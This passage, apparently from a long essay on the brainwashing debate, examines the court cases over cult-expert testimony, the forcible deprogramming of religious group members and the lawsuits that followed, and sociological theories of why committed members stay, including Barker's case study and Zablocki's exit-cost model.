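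Singer and Ofshe still had more to prove than their critics, because they were asking courts to excuse crimes and award damages based on their theory. According to Jensen, they also claimed they could identify how much pressure would overcome the will of a given type of person. It was reasonable to expect evidence for that before a jury heard it from a distinguished psychologist, particularly when many jurors already disliked the religion. But a scholar who cites *Fishman* as proof that brainwashing does not happen overstates the ruling, because a judge applying *Frye* could not have decided that question.

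### The experts go to court

In 1992 Singer and Ofshe sued the two professional associations and several scholars under federal racketeering law, claiming that the defendants had conspired against them and misled courts to end their work as expert witnesses. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case in August 1993. Introvigne quotes him as saying that racketeering laws "can have no role in sanctioning conduct motivated by academic and legal differences". The pair sued again under California law, but in June 1994 an Alameda County judge found that they had not shown a reasonable probability of success on any of their claims and ordered them to pay the defendants' legal fees.

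Their most suggestive evidence was a December 1989 meeting in New York where three sociologists and representatives of the Unification Church discussed whether the church might fund future projects. Introvigne, an ally of several of the defendants, says that Singer never showed that any money followed. In any case, the meeting could not explain the ethics board's rejection of her report, which came more than two years earlier.

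In their 1994 complaint, Singer and Ofshe accused the Association of misrepresenting what had happened by describing its decision as a rejection of the theory's scientific validity. Introvigne often quotes their sentence about this description and treats it as an admission, but Singer and Ofshe were not conceding that the description was accurate.

In 1991 Oliver Gasch, a federal judge in Washington, refused to let Singer testify in another suit over transcendental meditation, ruling that her theory lacked substantial scientific support. That July, lawyers in a different case filed a *Motion to Exclude Testimony of Margaret Singer* (1991), which argued that her theory lacked general acceptance, that the First Amendment barred any claim based on it, and that she was biased. New research could not have answered the First Amendment argument, because it did not depend on psychology. A California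 appeals court had already used the First Amendment in 1989 to throw out a claim that the Hare Krishna movement had falsely imprisoned a girl by brainwashing her.

Jensen's ruling did not bind other judges, and in 1993 the US Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in federal courts with a test in which general acceptance is one of several factors. Judges also consider whether anyone has tested the theory and how often it is wrong, and Singer could not answer either question from her interviews. Former members could still sue over lies told to recruit them, as Molko had.

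## Deprogramming and the forced reversal of belief

From the early 1970s, before psychologists and courts had settled the question of brainwashing, some parents who believed in it paid Ted Patrick to take their children out of religious groups and talk them out of the faith. Patrick had no formal education beyond high school. He started the organisation that grew into the Cult Awareness Network and trained many of the deprogrammers who followed him. In 1980 he claimed that families had hired him more than 2,000 times, but the total number of deprogrammings is unknown.

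### From the van to the renunciation

A deprogramming usually took the member by surprise. Men hired by her parents might seize her in the street and push her into a van. Carol Giambalvo, who worked for the Cult Awareness Network in the 1980s, says it was more common to hold people in their own homes, a cabin or a motel room. In his book *Let Our Children Go*, Patrick writes that he got a young man named Wes into a car by squeezing his groin until he doubled over, then shoving him in head first.

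The deprogrammers then argued with the member for days or weeks, often in shifts. Sylvia Buford, an associate of Patrick's, described five stages. The team first discredits the leader, then points out contradictions, such as a leader who preaches love but exploits his followers. The member starts to doubt at the "breaking point," then voices her own complaints, and finally identifies with the deprogrammers and thinks like an opponent of the group.

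Some deprogrammers burned pictures of the leader in front of the member. Giambalvo explains that they hoped to shock or frighten her into thinking again. They commonly told captives that nobody would let them go until they gave up the faith. Afterwards some people went to a rehabilitation centre such as Freedom Ranch in Tucson, Arizona, where former members worked as counsellors.

### The argument for force

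"What I do is not kidnapping," Patrick told *Playboy* in 1979. "What I do is rescuing." He meant that the cult had already imprisoned the person's mind. By this reasoning, if a recruit never really agreed to join, her wish to stay is not her own, and overruling it takes nothing from her. Ordinary argument will not persuade her, because the group has taught her to treat every doubt as a personal failing or the work of Satan, so somebody has to hold her until she takes in the facts. After that, she can choose for herself.

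Force can sometimes serve a person's choice. Anyone may grab a sleepwalker who is climbing over a balcony rail, since he has not decided to jump. He soon wakes up, and if he then says he wants to go back to bed, his rescuer lets go. A deprogrammer keeps holding his captive even when she says, calmly and repeatedly, that she wants to return to her church. He takes this as proof that the group still controls her, so nothing she says in favour of her faith can count as a free choice. He releases her when she says she no longer wants to return.

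The same reasoning also undermines the belief that deprogramming produces. If isolation and group pressure are enough to invalidate someone's agreement to join a group, they also invalidate her agreement to leave it. The deprogrammers cut the captive off from her friends, surround her with people who all hold one opinion, and grow friendly when she begins to share it. Schein's prisoner changed his mind in similar conditions, and he was locked in, whereas recruits at Boonville were not. In *Ex-Believers Gary Scharff and Barbara Underwood Battle the Dark Side* (Waggoner, 1980), Underwood, who joined the Unification Church in 1973, said that members had talked to her through the bathroom door. Patrick similarly said that one of his team always went to the bathroom with the captive, and that a guard slept in front of the bedroom door at night.

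A deprogrammer could answer that he supplies facts the church has hidden and restores the member's earlier opinions. The facts may well be true, but he could tell her them without confining her. Mose Durst, who led the church in America, complained that captives heard distorted charges and could not telephone the church to check them. Buford's last stage also does not restore an earlier opinion, because few recruits opposed the group before they met it.

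A better answer is that a deprogrammed woman goes home, where she can hear the church's side and return if she likes. If she still rejects the church two years later, her view is probably her own. That seems right, but the same reasoning must apply to a church member who lives among outsiders, reads the newspapers and stays. It also supports only the belief the deprogrammed woman ends up with and does not justify holding her captive.

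The argument for forced deprogramming has no obvious limit, because anyone who dislikes a commitment can say somebody else implanted it. In 1980 the parents of Susan Wirth, a 35-year-old San Francisco teacher, paid $27,000 to have her seized because of her left-wing politics. Her captors handcuffed her to a bed for two weeks, but she kept her politics. The next year an Ohio couple paid $8,000 to have their daughter taken from a lesbian relationship.

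### Parents as conservators

Parents who wanted to stay within the law could ask a judge for a conservatorship, which gives one adult legal control over another who cannot manage alone. In *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), five Unification Church members, all over 21, fought such orders in the California Court of Appeal. Their parents relied on a law covering anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons".

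The hearing in San Francisco lasted more than two weeks. A psychiatrist for the parents, who had interviewed each member for about an hour and a quarter, reported blunted emotions, childlike smiles, poor memories of childhood and a limited set of answers. A psychologist who had studied prisoners from the Korean War said the five members' drawings looked like drawings by prisoners. She conceded that her findings fitted no standard diagnosis. The members' own psychologist gave them three tests that he said would have revealed such symptoms, and found none.

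The trial judge gave the parents temporary custody without making a finding about anyone's mental state. "I could see the love here of a parent for his child," he said, adding that he did not have to go beyond that.

The appeal judges set the orders aside. They thought the words about artful persons might work for lost property but were too vague for the world of ideas, since advertising and television expose everyone to such people. California already had a mental health law for people so disabled that they could not feed, clothe or house themselves, and the parents had bypassed its safeguards. The judges wrote that accepting less would be "to license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control". They also held that the orders violated the members' religious freedom. They accepted that some of the testimony, if true, supported the brainwashing theory, and they did not find the theory false.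 In a footnote they said that both coercive persuasion and a hasty court order could take away a person's beliefs.

By then three of the five, including Underwood, had changed sides. They recanted after the trial judge's order and withdrew, so the ruling helped only the remaining two. Underwood's former lawyers said they could not tell whether she had signed her consent freely. While the case was pending, the California Court of Appeal had forbidden the parents to use anyone to change the members' beliefs. The court could have investigated whether the parents had obeyed, but decided that an inquiry would mostly upset families that had probably settled down.

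Underwood told Waggoner that she had listened to the deprogrammers because she wanted to know why some of her friends had left. Her first talk with Gary Scharff, a former member who had testified for the parents, lasted about 12 hours. She came to resent that Moon had gold-plated flatware while his followers slept on the floor. She later studied at Berkeley, married Scharff, wrote a book about the church with her mother, and helped deprogramme others.

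A person might reach her reasons freely, and she still held them nearly three years later. But by 1980 her marriage, her book and part of her income were all tied to her opposition to the church. If she had begun to miss the church, she would have had something to lose by returning, as members do by leaving.

Supporters of conservatorships also tried to change the law. New York's legislature passed bills in 1980 and 1981 that would have allowed such orders, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed both.

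### Sixteen days in Minneapolis

*Peterson v. Sorlien*, decided by the Supreme Court of Minnesota in 1980, concerned Susan Jungclaus Peterson, a 21-year-old student who had joined The Way, a ministry that sold taped courses at $85 a person. On 24 May 1976 her father, without asking a judge, collected her from college and drove her to a house in Minneapolis, where the deprogrammer Kathy Mills met them. Peterson lay curled up on a bed, crying, with her fingers in her ears, and pleaded with several people to let her go. At one point she rushed at her father, and he held her arms for about half an hour. She testified that Mills threatened to have her committed to a state hospital.

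By Wednesday she was friendly. Over the next two weeks she went roller-skating, played softball within sight of two police officers, and flew to Ohio, where she walked alone, bought a puppy, did business at a bank and talked to an FBI agent who was checking that she was safe. She also spoke every day to her fiancé, who was still in The Way and begged her to come back. On 9 June her parents asked her to sign a paper releasing them from liability. She refused, walked out, waved down a police car, rejoined her fiancé at The Way's headquarters and then sued.

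A jury cleared her parents and the others of false imprisonment, but it ordered Mills and the owner of the house to pay a total of $10,002 for causing emotional distress. The Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld the verdict. It found that Peterson had stayed willingly for at least 13 of the 16 days, and that because she later cooperated, the first three were not false imprisonment either. The majority thought that The Way might have impaired her capacity to consent and that she regained it only after three days of deprogramming, so it disregarded her early refusals.

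The majority did not consider what its reasoning implied about Peterson's return to The Way. If she had recovered her judgement by the first Thursday, she presumably still had it when she went back on 9 June. By the theory that excused her confinement, her membership from then on would have been her own choice. If she had never recovered her judgement, her cooperation could not have excused the confinement. The court could avoid this problem only by supposing that she recovered, consented for thirteen days and then lost her judgement again just as she left, and it cited no evidence of that.

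Justice Wahl, dissenting, thought it plain that the father had imprisoned his daughter, because her consent on Thursday did not excuse confining her since Monday. In Wahl's view, parents who use force take the risk that it will fail. Justice Otis added that an adult in confinement may assent "possibly from exhaustion or fatigue", and that the new rule did not require a doctor or judge to confirm that anything was wrong with her. The thirteen days are still strong evidence that she stayed willingly during that time, since a captive who wants to leave does not usually pass up a chance to ask an FBI agent for help, but they do not show that she consented to the confinement before then.

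The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota was less forgiving in *Eilers v. Coy* (1984). The judge directed a verdict of false imprisonment against deprogrammers who had held a man in 1982, which judges do when they think a reasonable jury could reach only one conclusion.

### Jason Scott and the Cult Awareness Network

Jason Scott escaped from his deprogrammers by pretending to agree with them. In 1991 Scott, who was 18, and two of his younger brothers belonged to a Pentecostal church near Seattle. Their mother, a former member, hired the deprogrammer Rick Ross. According to Phoenix New Times' *Cult Expert Must Pay*, Ross watched as three men handcuffed Scott, taped his mouth shut and put him in a van. They drove him for more than two hours to a rented beach house. The Seattle Times' *Supreme Court Rules Against Anti-Cult Network* (1999) reported that they held him for five days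 before his pretence worked.

Until Scott escaped, his captors could have believed that the deprogramming had worked. Under the Minnesota rule, Ross might have argued that Scott had assented "at some juncture" and so had no claim for false imprisonment. A court that relies on later assent needs some way to tell whether the captive changed his mind or only pretended to so that he could escape.

Ross had also deprogrammed Scott's two younger brothers, and both gave up the church. Because they were under 18, their mother could legally arrange this. The law protected Scott because of his age, without requiring anyone to show that his judgement was better than theirs.

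A criminal jury acquitted Ross, but in September 1995 a federal jury in Scott's civil suit awarded Scott nearly $5 million. Of this, the Cult Awareness Network owed $87,500 in compensatory damages and $1 million in punitive damages, and Ross owed about $3 million. CESNUR's *The Crisis of the U.S. Anti-Cult Movement* (1999) says Scott changed his mind about the deprogramming several times, and he eventually settled with Ross for $5,000 and 200 hours of Ross's professional services.

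Scott's mother had called a community hotline in Seattle, which referred her to a local group called Parent Awareness. Shirley Landa, a volunteer there, recommended Ross. Landa was also an unpaid contact for the network. The network appealed, but in April 1998 a panel of appeal judges upheld the award, ruling that Landa had acted for the network and that the network's members routinely referred callers to deprogrammers.

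In the Ninth Circuit's *Scott v. Ross* (1998), seven judges wanted the full court to rehear the case. Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for them, pointed out that the network had only four paid employees, had not known of the referral, and had a policy against illegal deprogramming. He argued that referring parents to someone who deprogrammed minors was lawful, so the network's practice of making referrals did not prove that it approved of abducting adults. He compared the network to the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, which the US Supreme Court had refused to hold liable for violence during a boycott that its local organiser led. Judge Mary Schroeder replied that the jury had enough evidence to find that Landa was acting solely for the network.

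Kozinski's worry about small organisations is reasonable, but he was outvoted, and the US Supreme Court let the award stand in March 1999. By then the network was bankrupt, and a coalition that included active Scientologists had bought its name and telephone number. A parent who rang for help with Scientology could have reached people who sympathised with it. Christianity Today reported that Scott's lawyer in the suit also worked for the Church of Scientology.

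The verdict made abducting adults a financial risk for everyone involved, and many people say it marked the end of forcible deprogramming in the United States. The jury did not have to decide whether Scott's church had brainwashed him.

### Twelve years in a Tokyo apartment

Forcible deprogramming lasted longer in Japan. Relatives of Toru Goto, a member of the Unification Church (now the Family Federation), abducted him in September 1995 and confined him in a Tokyo apartment until February 2008. Much of the English-language reporting on him comes from the church and its sympathisers, but Japanese courts accepted the main points of his account. The Family Federation's *Tokyo Court Rules in Favor of Unificationist Held Captive* says that his captors stopped giving him solid food and that he was severely emaciated when they put him out of the apartment.

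In January 2014 the Tokyo District Court awarded Touru Goto about $47,000, The Washington Times (2014) reported. The court found that professional deprogrammers had played a key part in guiding his relatives. That November the Tokyo High Court raised the damages. It ordered his brother, sister-in-law and sister to pay 22 million yen, the deprogrammer Takashi Miyamura 11 million, and Yasutomo Matsunaga, an evangelical pastor, 4.4 million, according to Fautré's *Kidnappers and deprogrammers to pay dozens of million yen* (2014). The relatives' 22 million was worth about 150,000 euros, or roughly 12,000 euros for each year of captivity. *Final victory for Mr. Touru Goto* (FOREF, 2015) reports that Japan's Supreme Court dismissed the defendants' appeals on 29 September 2015.

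Some people still doubted that he had been a captive. The journalist Eito Suzuki called him a *hikikomori*, someone who shuts himself away at home. In January 2025 the Tokyo District Court ruled that this was defamatory (Sekai Nippo, *Eito Suzuki’s Remarks Deemed Defamatory*, 2025).

Goto came out still believing in Moon. One man's endurance is weak evidence of how other captives would fare, and his case is famous partly because the deprogramming failed. But it poses a problem for the theory used to justify deprogramming. According to that theory, a few weeks of lectures and affection can take away a person's power to leave a faith, yet twelve years of confinement could not make Goto give up his. His captors might have replied that the church's control was too strong. But then nothing he did could have counted against them, because they could explain a recantation as a cure and a refusal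 as continued control.

USCIRF, a US government commission that monitors religious freedom abroad, found that Japanese police and prosecutors rarely pursued such abductions, often citing lack of evidence. It also found that the number of abductions had fallen dramatically over about ten years. Abductions of Jehovah's Witnesses largely stopped after a court declared one illegal in August 2002.

### How often it worked

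Michael Langone surveyed parents who had attempted a deprogramming and reported in 1984 that 63 per cent of the children left their groups. The other 37 per cent went back, but a quarter of those later left on their own, so about 72 per cent eventually left.

To judge the 63 per cent, one needs to know how many would have left anyway. In Barker's London study, roughly six joiners in ten left within two years without a deprogrammer. Critics have used such comparisons to argue that deprogramming did worse than doing nothing. This is a little unfair, because deprogrammers got their results in days or weeks. Some of the people they worked on had also been members for years (Underwood for nearly four), and by then the recruits who leave easily had gone. But nobody compared deprogrammed members with similar members whose parents left them alone, so the effect of deprogramming is unknown.

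Three-quarters of the people who went back had not left again by the time of the survey. Perhaps the deprogramming attempt hardened them against their parents, or only the most committed members could resist it. Underwood and Scharff met one such person in Australia, a member of five and a half years who did not give in during 13 days of deprogramming.

Deprogramming could do harm even when it succeeded. Saul Levine, a psychiatrist, doubted that it helped many people. To accept it, a former member had to believe that others had controlled her mind, and Levine thought this belief could leave her permanently anxious about her own choices and dependent on other people's advice.

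### Former members as witnesses

Deprogramming also distorted the evidence for brainwashing, which came largely from former members. In 1981 the psychologist Trudy Solomon published a survey of people who had left the Unification Church, which found that their attitudes to the church varied with how much contact they had with deprogrammers and others in the anti-cult movement. She concluded that the anti-cult movement had become their reference group, the people against whom they checked their own opinions, whether they had sought it out or their parents had forced it on them.

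Solomon's critics offered two other explanations. Former members who still like the church will avoid its enemies, so dislike may come before contact. Contact with them may also have taught people true things about the church. The first explanation doesn't apply to people whom deprogrammers abducted, because they didn't choose the contact. But selection still affects surveys of former members, because people usually return to their group when a deprogramming fails. The deprogrammed people in such a survey are therefore mostly those who came to accept the deprogrammers' view.

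The influence of deprogramming on former members' accounts matters most for the early evidence, because deprogrammed people made up 70 per cent of the early survey of former members, against 13 per cent of Langone's later one. Molko and Leal, too, did not describe losing their will until after they had been deprogrammed. Their accounts may still be accurate, but someone who has been told for days that she was brainwashed will readily think of that explanation when a lawyer asks why she stayed. *The “Seiron Magazine” Report on the Unification Church Case in Japan* (Takita, 2024) claims that most of the former members who sued the church there had also been deprogrammed. Takita wrote the report for *Seiron*, a conservative Japanese monthly, and a magazine sympathetic to new religions republished it in English, so the claim needs an independent count.

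However, deprogrammers cannot have caused all the distress that former members report. In Langone's later survey, 83 per cent remembered anxiety or fear after leaving and 67 per cent remembered depression, although 60 per cent had left without any intervention. Even if all 40 of every 100 respondents who had not left unaided were anxious or afraid, at least 43 of the 60 who had left unaided were too, or 72 per cent. By the same calculation, at least 45 per cent of those who left unaided remembered depression. The calculation shows only that at least 7 per cent or so of them called their time in the group very harmful, because 44 per cent of the whole sample did.

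These are lower limits for this sample, which came from people who had contacted critics of cults. Seventy per cent had received counselling since leaving, and contented former members had less reason to get in touch. Distress is also weak evidence of how a commitment began, since people who leave a marriage they freely entered are often anxious and depressed too. Underwood wrote in her book that she was often depressed as "a lone student" at a crowded university after years of believing that she served the world.

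### Exit counselling

By the early 1990s many deprogrammers had given up force. They called themselves exit counsellors and insisted that an adult member agree to meet them. The family usually arranged the meeting, the counsellor explained who he was and what he did, and the member could leave at any time. As before, much of the work was giving members information about the group and trying to help them think about it critically. Giambalvo became an advocate of the voluntary approach. Its supporters also thought it worked better, because a frightened or furious captive is unlikely to trust anyone.

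There is little evidence on whether they were right. One outpatient clinic reported success in about two-thirds of 17 cases, close to the figure in Langone's survey of deprogramming. But the clinic also counted a case as a success if the client stayed in the group and dealt with another problem the therapists thought more basic.

In practice the two methods could be hard to tell apart. In 1976 Scharff's father persuaded him to meet a former member, and Scharff was so sure of his beliefs that he agreed to talk with anybody for a week. A court order that his father had requested then required him to keep listening. Only the first week resembled exit counselling, and nobody can tell whether it would have been enough on its own.

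Exit counselling also involves pressure. A member may find it much harder to walk away from her weeping mother than from a stranger lecturing her. But if she hears her family out, knowing she is free to walk out, and decides to leave her church, most people would call that her own decision. They should say the same of a recruit who joined under similar pressure from affectionate members, provided she also knew whom she was dealing with and could go home. Molko and Leal at first did not know who was recruiting them.

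## Why committed members stay

Someone who leaves a strict group after ten years may lose a great deal, while a guest who goes home after a weekend workshop loses very little. Some defenders of the brainwashing theory therefore use it to explain why people stay, and Barker's workshop counts cannot test that explanation. But Barker has also published a detailed account of a committed member, a convicted hijacker she calls Amy, whom she had known for about ten years by then.

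### From yoga classes to the training centre

Amy came from what most people would call a good home, but she found her father overbearing and wanted to get away from him before she was quite ready to live alone. She had lost faith in traditional religion, disliked capitalism and communism, and wanted to make her mark. The group behind her yoga classes ran schools for orphans and sent relief to disaster areas. It also had strict rules and an uncompromising morality, which may have felt familiar to her. "The ideology fitted my way of thinking before joining," she told Barker.

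The group divided the world into good and bad, and counted members' families among the bad. Amy gave up her family and old friends, and came to believe she had nowhere else to turn. At first the other members seemed friendly and loving, but she later found it hard to get close to any of them. "Everyone had their own problems and didn't want to know about yours," she said. Full members were celibate, and if two people of either sex became too attached, the leaders might send them to different parts of the world.

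Amy therefore had nobody to check her doubts with. The other members all seemed to agree with the leaders, and she could not tell how many were keeping quiet as she was. On the rare occasions when she voiced a doubt, she was told to stop intellectualising, surrender more completely and perhaps meditate longer. Any doubt thus became a sign of her own failing. Members fasted regularly, and those who broke minor rules had to fast for longer. The fasting, poor diet and short nights sometimes left Amy physically weak.

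One member had not heard of the group's guru when she joined. Older members showed her pictures of him and told her stories, and in time she came to believe that he spoke to her in dreams. He almost certainly did not know she existed. "At that time I'd have followed anyone who gave me attention," she said. Yet part of her disliked him, and her first thought on seeing him was that he was ugly.

Amy went to the training centre in South America hoping to advance towards enlightenment and a higher rank. She knew she could never rise far, because the group placed Asians above Westerners and men above women. Under the trainer there, she feared failing the examinations for the next spiritual stage even more than punishment. After she was sexually abused, she became numb. "In the end, I just didn't feel," she said. The trainer encouraged one girl to kill herself as a revolutionary gesture and wrote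 the leaflets that others handed out when she died.

### Too late to stop

A more senior trainee thought up the hijacking, with the trainer's encouragement. She had been an ardent communist and was now just as ardently anti-communist. The hijackers planned to force a plane to land behind the Iron Curtain, where their leader would commit suicide on the runway to draw attention to the cause. Amy was to pose as an innocent bystander and write a report of what happened. She also carried a flammable substance on board in a juice bottle.

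Shortly before the flight, a member who ranked above Amy told her not to take part. She could have withdrawn simply by obeying, but she felt that she had "gone too far to stop". The attempt failed soon after take-off. A court sentenced her to six months for aiding and abetting, most of which she had already spent in custody.

When Amy got out, she still felt she had nowhere else to go, so she went back to the movement despite considerable misgivings. Her trainer's superiors had removed him, though she later heard that they had reinstated him. Eventually she became close to another disillusioned member, and they escaped together. It took them some time to build a life that filled the gap the movement had left, and they still thought it had some very good sides. Looking back, Amy freely admitted that she had wanted her moment of glory. She had expected people to listen once she explained the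 ideals behind what the movement had done.

### Neither evil nor brainwashed

Barker thinks calling Amy evil would explain very little. Amy was an idealistic and rather naive young woman who became a terrorist and later an exemplary citizen, so an evil nature would have had to appear and then disappear. Knowing what happened to her at each stage is more useful.

Barker objects to "brainwashed" for a similar reason. Nobody could have pressed a button to turn the first Amy into the second, and the word mostly expresses the speaker's distaste for the result. People who say Amy must have been unable to refuse because she did not refuse are arguing in a circle. Barker compares her with Susan, who went through with her wedding because her mother had arranged everything and the presents had come. Susan also felt it was too late to back out, but few people would say her mother had brainwashed her.

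Even members who seemed completely under a leader's control sometimes refused an order. Amy's trainer once suggested that the trainees throw a troublesome member into a fire, but they would not. In another group, a woman let her baby starve because her husband, the leader, told her that God wanted the child to have only breast milk, which she could not supply. She then refused to carry the body above her head in a ritual. A young man beat other members, including his brother, on his guru's orders. He left soon after the guru told him that God disliked his sandals.

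These refusals are good evidence against the picture of members as robots. They are weaker evidence that the same people could have refused the earlier orders, because someone may be able to resist one demand and not another. Barker accepts that group pressure might become irresistible for certain people under certain conditions, and her 2013 remark about an "almost irresistible" degree of control, apparently over Amy, goes further. But obedience alone cannot explain why Amy boarded the plane after a superior had told her not to. Her wish for glory and her sense of having gone too far explain it better, though she may also have thought that the trainer's word counted for more than the superior's.

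### The price of leaving

Benjamin Zablocki, an American sociologist who had lived among and studied communes, tried from the late 1990s to turn brainwashing into a testable theory. In his theory, leaders attract members by ordinary charm and persuasion, and some groups then use brainwashing to keep them. Zablocki (2005) says the same division applies to the Chinese prisons, except that the police obtained the prisoners by force.

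Zablocki uses "brainwashing" to mean a process that an observer could in principle watch. The leaders of a group that is totalist in Lifton's sense isolate a member and try to make her into a "deployable agent", someone who obeys uncritically even when nobody is watching. They first strip away her old identity by having her confess repeatedly and by alternating harshness with kindness. She then comes to rely on the group for her beliefs and her comfort, and finally feels reborn as a new person. If the process works, she accepts whatever the leader believes at the moment, a condition Zablocki calls hyper credulity, and her self-esteem depends on belonging. She then panics at the thought of losing her place, so she will do almost anything to keep it.

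The panic is a sign of high exit costs, which Zablocki defines as the member perceives them, whether or not she is right. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, mentions members who have cut off their outside friends and given the group everything they own. Zablocki's *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) presents brainwashing as only one of the things that can raise exit costs.

He proposes to measure exit costs by the bribe it would take to get a member to leave. Someone who would go for $1,000 has lower exit costs than someone who would refuse anything less than $1,000,000. The idea is clear, but the bribe measures two things at once. Let *a* be how much a member prefers life inside to the life she could eventually have outside, and let *x* be what she would lose in getting from one to the other. She stays as long as *a* + *x* is greater than zero, and the same sum is the smallest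 bribe that would tempt her out. Here are some invented figures for one woman, in thousands of dollars:

| | Second month | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| How much she prefers life inside (*a*) | 20 | −20 |
| What leaving would cost her (*x*) | 5 | 45 |
| Bribe needed (*a* + *x*) | 25 | 25 |

In her second month, a member might stay because she likes living in the group. By her fifth year she might prefer to live elsewhere, but stay because she has given away her savings and her sister no longer writes. An outsider would see a loyal member both times, and it would take the same bribe to make her leave. To tell the difference, a researcher would also have to ask whether she would go if nothing made it hard to leave. She might not answer honestly, even to herself, if she has learned to treat such thoughts as sins.

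### What would count against the theory

Zablocki says part of his theory would be refuted for a particular group if members obeyed uncritically during the process but stopped when it ended. It would also count against the theory if exit costs were no higher after the process than before. But a before-and-after comparison is too easy a test, because leaving a job or a marriage also gets harder with time. Researchers should compare members who went through the process with others who had been in the group just as long but had not gone through it.

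The theory also predicts that a group will watch its members less once it can trust them to obey unsupervised, and that this will save more money and effort than the brainwashing takes. If leaders ran such a programme for years and still had to guard everyone, that would count against this part of the theory.

Zablocki also suggests a way to tell uncritical obedience from real agreement when a group's doctrine changes. If members agree because they have thought about it, some should change their minds before the leader and some after. If they are simply obeying, the leader will change first and they will quickly follow. But people who sincerely believe that their leader receives revelations will also wait for him to speak, and they may have their own reasons, even good ones, for believing it. The test can therefore show that members trust their leader, but not how they came to trust him.

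In his 2005 article, Zablocki defends the theory as testable but does not try to prove it true. Amy's story fits only part of it. Her exit costs were high, as her return after prison shows, but an uncritically obedient agent would probably have stayed off the plane when a superior told her to.

### Scientology's Rehabilitation Project Force

Stephen Kent, a Canadian sociologist, thought he had found a programme of this kind in the Church of Scientology. Its most committed staff belong to the Sea Organization, or Sea Org, and sign a billion-year contract. In January 1974 L. Ron Hubbard, the founder, set up the Rehabilitation Project Force for Sea Org members he considered disloyal or troublesome. Scientology describes it as a way to correct staff members' problems so that they can stay. *Brainwashing in Scientology's Rehabilitation Project Force (RPF)* (Kent, 2000) describes it as an attempt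 to regain their commitment by force.

He found five practices in every account from outside Scientology: forcible confinement, physical mistreatment, social mistreatment such as restrictions on speech, intensive study of doctrine, and forced confessions. Homer Schomer, who went through the programme on Hubbard's ship, testified that he slept in the lower hold on mattresses that were due to be thrown out. He got at most seven hours' sleep and had to study for five hours a day. The rest of the time he scrubbed decks, cleaned toilets and painted. He could not speak to the crew unless they spoke first. Vicki Aznaran had sent dozens of people to the programme and been through it herself as she rose in the organisation. She said that on a later occasion she had a fever from an infection and the guards would not let her see a doctor. Scientology officials have denied that abuse took place.

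Kent was responding to critics of the brainwashing concept, several of whom had said that the word was justified only where a group locked people up and mistreated them without their informed consent. Kent replied that the Rehabilitation Project Force met this standard, and that scholars had overlooked it because they were studying how groups gained members, while this programme was meant to keep existing ones.

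If the accounts are accurate, Kent was right that Scientology's programme resembled Chinese thought reform. But the closer the resemblance, the less the case shows about people who are free to leave. Guards and locked doors can keep someone in a building whether or not giving up membership has become harder for her. Members who accepted the programme because they feared expulsion from Scientology are more relevant, but Kent could not determine how many there were.

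Kent also had little evidence about how well the programme worked. He interviewed eight people who had been through it, collected documents from fifteen more, and had accounts from eleven people who said they had seen it in operation. One former official claimed to have brought nearly 300 people into it in fourteen months. People who finished had to write or sign a statement praising the programme before they could leave, so their praise is poor evidence that it changed their minds. Most of Kent's informants had left Scientology, so for them the programme had failed or its effect had worn off. Nobody knows what share of the others went back to work as believers and what share had just learned to keep quiet.

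The Hamburg interior ministry, which ran a task force against Scientology, published Kent's work, and other scholars disputed it. Lorne Dawson, another sociologist, accused him of prejudice and of relying too much on former members, whose views deprogrammers might have shaped. In *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, Kent and Lindquist (2020) answer that none of the former members Kent interviewed had been through deprogramming or exit counselling, and that he also used court records and Scientology's own documents. This is a good answer to the point about deprogrammers, but they are less convincing when they present the dispute as one between evidence and ideology, because Kent was a party to it. Kent also replied to criticism from J. Gordon Melton, an American historian of religion, and to a European study of the programme in *Scientology and the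 European Human Rights Debate* (2003).

To defend the use of former members' accounts, Kent and Lindquist cite a study in which Zablocki compared 105 people who had left new religious communities with 176 who still believed. The former members' answers were no less consistent than those of the believers, or of 109 members of non-religious communes. This is evidence against the idea that former members make up their stories as they go along. But consistent accounts can still be wrong, and a believer and a former member can each describe the same years consistently while disagreeing about nearly everything that happened.

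### Anthony's objection

Dick Anthony, a psychologist who had advised lawyers for several new religions, attacked Zablocki's theory in a 103-page chapter. He accused Zablocki of "tactical ambiguity", which meant dropping the discredited claim that cults destroy free will and then bringing it back in vaguer language about members who feel trapped and cannot get out. Anthony also argued that Zablocki had no way to tell brainwashing from an intense but ordinary religious conversion.

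Zablocki replied by dividing the chapter into 98 propositions and asking whether each disputed his theory, was relevant to it and was correct. He found none that passed all three tests, though he was judging criticism of his own work. He said that in about a third of them, Anthony had confused being unable to leave with finding it very difficult to leave. Every society makes some actions difficult, and sociologists can study that difficulty without saying anything about free will. According to Zablocki, brainwashed people are unfree only in the way everyone is, "hemmed in on all sides as we are by social and cultural constraints".

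This is a good defence of exit costs. A woman who stays because leaving would cost her everything may understand her situation perfectly. But Zablocki's theory also includes hyper credulity, in which a member has little or no critical inclination to resist a new belief. That claim concerns the member's judgement, and it comes close to saying that her agreement has been overridden. Anthony found a similar claim in a 1998 article, where Zablocki wrote that long-term battering can wear down a wife's "capacity to make independent decisions about leaving", and saw no significant difference in abused cult members. Zablocki replied that such wives often imagine the costs of leaving to be higher than they are. Overestimating a cost is different from losing the capacity to decide, so Anthony was right that the theory shifts between the two claims, but wrong to conclude that the part about costs must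 fail as well.

The sociologist Janja Lalich, who spent years in a small political party that she later called a cult, has a related idea called bounded choice. Kent and Lindquist quote her as saying that a member's free will "has not been taken away, but it has been restricted and distorted". Restriction leaves a person with fewer options or makes them harder to take, while distortion affects how she sees them. A member might suffer one without the other, so researchers need to measure them separately.

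Zablocki answered the point about conversion by saying that the distinction between brainwashing and conversion matters only to people who have already decided that one is bad and the other good. He did not claim that his process could be told apart from conversion, and he regarded brainwashing as ethically neutral. Schein and colleagues had said much the same of their own model. So even if all of Zablocki's predictions came true, we would still need another argument to show that a brainwashed member's commitment was not her own.

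### Most members leave

Anthony argued that if totalist groups trap their members, fewer people should leave them than leave other groups. Zablocki admitted that he had no evidence of lower turnover but said that turnover was the wrong measure, because many organisations lose most of their recruits and keep a small, devoted core. His objection is reasonable, since the many recruits in Barker's London study who soon left the Unification Church may never have gone through anything like his three phases. But if people who did go through them left as readily as similar members who had not, it would be hard to believe that the process had raised their exit costs by much.

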